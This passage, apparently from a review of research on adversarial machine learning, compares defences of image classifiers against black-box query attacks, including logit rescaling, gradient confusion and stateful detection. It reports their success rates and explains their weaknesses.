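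Fu and colleagues tested DLD with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended models classified correctly, using a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 2,500 queries. They also tried three adapted versions of the attack, which sometimes reverse direction or accept an apparently worse image. The table gives the accuracy of one network, a WideResNet-50.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary Square Attack | Most damaging of the four versions |
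|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, reversed slopes | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, wave | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

DLD has the best result in the last column, 60.9%, but the adapted attack behind it was weak. The same version left 58.1% accuracy on the undefended network, where the ordinary attack left 1.6%. The 60.9% is therefore due more to the weak attack than to DLD, and a better adapted attack might lower it much further. Fu and colleagues describe the result as an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but four versions of one attack are too few to support that claim.

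They also prove that an ordinary search is very unlikely to succeed against a randomised form of DLD, even with unlimited queries. For example, if no step can change the margin by more than 0.6, the bound on the success probability is $0.5^9$, or 0.2%. Yet the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on about 28% of images. The proof assumes small steps and a starting margin of at least $\tau$, but Square Attack's first move changes the whole image by the full budget.

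A defence that preserves the label can still distort the model's confidence. In a two-class model, a margin of 5.9 between the raw scores corresponds to 99.7% confidence, but DLD would return a margin of 0.03, or 51% confidence. This would badly mislead a user who relies on the confidence, for instance to send doubtful cases to a human.

### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the logits by a random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. This changes the ratio between any two class probabilities from $p_i/p_j$ to

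$$\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too, but the confidence can change a lot. At the starting point of the four-input classifier, where the true probability is 0.731, $m = 0.5$ gives 0.622 and $m = 10$ gives 0.99995. Lowering input $a$ by 0.1 would change the true probability by only 0.04, which the attacker is unlikely to notice among changes this large.

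The table shows attack success rates on the ImageNet ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
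| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 67.6% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

With the widest range of $m$, the successful Square Attacks took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. The attack seems to have succeeded almost immediately or not at all, as we would expect if a misleading early score blocked later progress.

Averaging helps less here than against input noise. On the CIFAR10 network, averaging ten readings per proposal raised Square Attack's success rate from 40% to 55% for the narrow range of $m$ and from 36% to 43% for the wide one. Most values of $m$ in the wide range are so large that the probabilities saturate, so a service with this setting returns little more than labels. If the top logit leads by 1, about 98% of the answers will have a probability of exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the average of ten will usually be 1 as well.

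Averaging may also be the wrong test of RLS, because multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change Croce and Hein's DLR loss. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits. Such an attacker could compute this loss, so RLS may hide less than their experiments suggest.

RLS makes the scores that users receive less well calibrated. On CIFAR10, it raised the expected calibration error from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrow range and 0.045 with the wide one. Input noise of 0.02 raised the error to 0.045 and also reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

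### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use the exact gradient for defence. The defender has the model and can compute the gradient of the true margin $f$ for every query. The method then looks for a new set of probabilities whose margin $\tilde f$ has a gradient that points as far away from the true one as possible:

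$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le 0.5.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the vector of probabilities the model computes, and $\tilde y$ is the vector it returns. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, so the limit of 0.5 lets the defender move about a quarter of the total probability between classes. The method keeps the top label unchanged. Solving the problem exactly would be circular, because the returned scores determine the gradient that the defender is trying to choose. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the altered logits respond to the input as the original ones do.

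The table gives success rates for several attacks on a CIFAR10 ResNet-18, with a limit of 1,000 queries. BruSLeAttack changes only a small number of pixels, and the other attacks use an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

| Attack | No defence | AAA, wave | RLS | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 43.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 32.1% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandits | 98.0% | 38.1% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
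| BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 66.8% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

The defence compared less well with other defences on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, while AAA reduced it to 26.7%.

The change in the gradient's direction can explain only part of these results. On ten ImageNet images, the gradient implied by the returned scores was often about 50 degrees from the true one. On ten CIFAR10 images, the average was around 25 to 28 degrees. An attacker who follows a direction 50 degrees off still makes 64% as much progress per small step as one who follows the true gradient. For a search with very small random steps, the chance of misjudging a step is the angle divided by 180 degrees, which gives 28% at 50 degrees and about 15% on CIFAR10. Such errors would slow attacks but probably wouldn't stop two thirds of them. Another possible cause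 is that the defender solves a separate problem for each query, so the returned scores may jump between neighbouring images.

Gradient confusion distorts the scores more than the defences that Javeri and colleagues compared it with. Its average $\ell_1$ change on ImageNet was 0.58, slightly above the intended limit, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.28 for AAA. Computing the gradients also adds about 15% to the time per query.

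Its test against informed attackers is not convincing. On the vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded 24.0% of the time with averaging and 30.1% with the tactic that had defeated AAA, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary attack. Averaging can't help against a defence that always returns the same answer to the same query, and the other tactic was designed for AAA. An attack built for gradient confusion would be a better test.

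### Detecting similar queries

In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed detecting attacks by their many similar queries. This approach is known as stateful detection because the service has to store earlier queries. Their system uses a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then compares that list with those of earlier images from the same account. If too many are close together, the service can ban the account.

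An attacker with several accounts can avoid this check. Blacklight, published in 2022, therefore compares each query with those from all users. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, divides the image into short pieces and computes a hash of each piece, a short code that is the same for identical content. Blacklight flags a query as suspicious if it shares many hashes with an earlier one. Qin and colleagues object that an attacker can spread queries over a long period, which forces the service to store and search a long history.

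In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt can defeat such systems. A detector's reactions give the attacker information about how much difference between images it tolerates. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out another weakness in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. Comparing images thoroughly is slow, so detectors use fast approximations, which can treat two very similar images as different.

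Lee and colleagues tested two label-only attacks, adapted by Feng's method, on 20 ImageNet images protected by Blacklight. HopSkipJump succeeded on 35% of them with about 23,000 queries, and Boundary Attack on 55% with about 41,000. Without a defence, HopSkipJump needed roughly 20,000 to 24,000 queries and Boundary Attack 30,000 to 35,000, so evading the detector did not greatly increase the number of queries in a successful attack. Neither adapted attack succeeded on CIFAR10.

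Checking only for similar queries also causes false alarms, since successive frames from a security camera can look much like an attack's queries. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second check, based on the order of the model's scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to drift over time. Their system first collects similar queries, using secret random choices to make the comparison harder to predict. Once it has at least 15, it tests whether successive scores are correlated.

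They hid attack queries among thousands of unrelated images and camera frames. On ImageNet, their system detected almost all of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the innocent ones on average, and up to 9% in the test with Boundary Attack. Blacklight with its standard settings detected 91% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 42% of the innocent ones. When they tuned it to avoid false alarms, it detected only 54% of the attack queries. A false-alarm rate of 6% would be a serious problem for a service with a million queries a day, although ordinary traffic probably contains fewer near-duplicates than this test did.

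The second check relies on innocent images not producing a trend in the scores. It flagged none of 100 sequences of successive camera frames, but a film of an object slowly coming closer could well produce such a trend. Lee and colleagues tried Feng's method only against the similarity check, and neither of the adapted attacks succeeded. This leaves open how the second check would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

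The system can also detect attacks too late. It needed an average of 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet, and detection begins only after 15 similar queries. Square Attack sometimes succeeds with its first image, as it often did on VGG-16.

### What these defences leave in place

AAA, DLD, RLS and gradient confusion all return the label that the original model chose, so the decision boundary doesn't move and the model still misclassifies every adversarial image that it misclassified before the defence. A white-box attacker can ignore the altered scores and compute the gradient of the original model. This resembles gradient masking, except that the defence hides the original scores from an attacker who sends queries.

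Altering scores also has no effect on label-only attacks. Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both acknowledge this, though Dashtbani and colleagues reply that such attacks need many more queries. An attacker with good surrogates may need very few, since many of the first images from Cai and colleagues' ensemble search succeeded without any feedback from the target. Altering scores would not have stopped those images, and a detector looking for a series of similar queries would not have found one.

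Some defenders combine these methods with adversarial training, which does change the decision boundary. Qin and colleagues report that adding noise to an adversarially trained model's inputs improved its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

Dashtbani and colleagues concede that an attacker could remove the effect of their randomness by repeating queries enough times, but argue that the defence is still useful because the extra queries make an attack more expensive and easier to detect. At Clarifai's 2018 price, repeating every query of a median NES attack ten times would have raised its cost from about $22 to $271 per image. Whether that would deter an attacker depends on how much a wrong answer is worth to them and how good a surrogate they can get.
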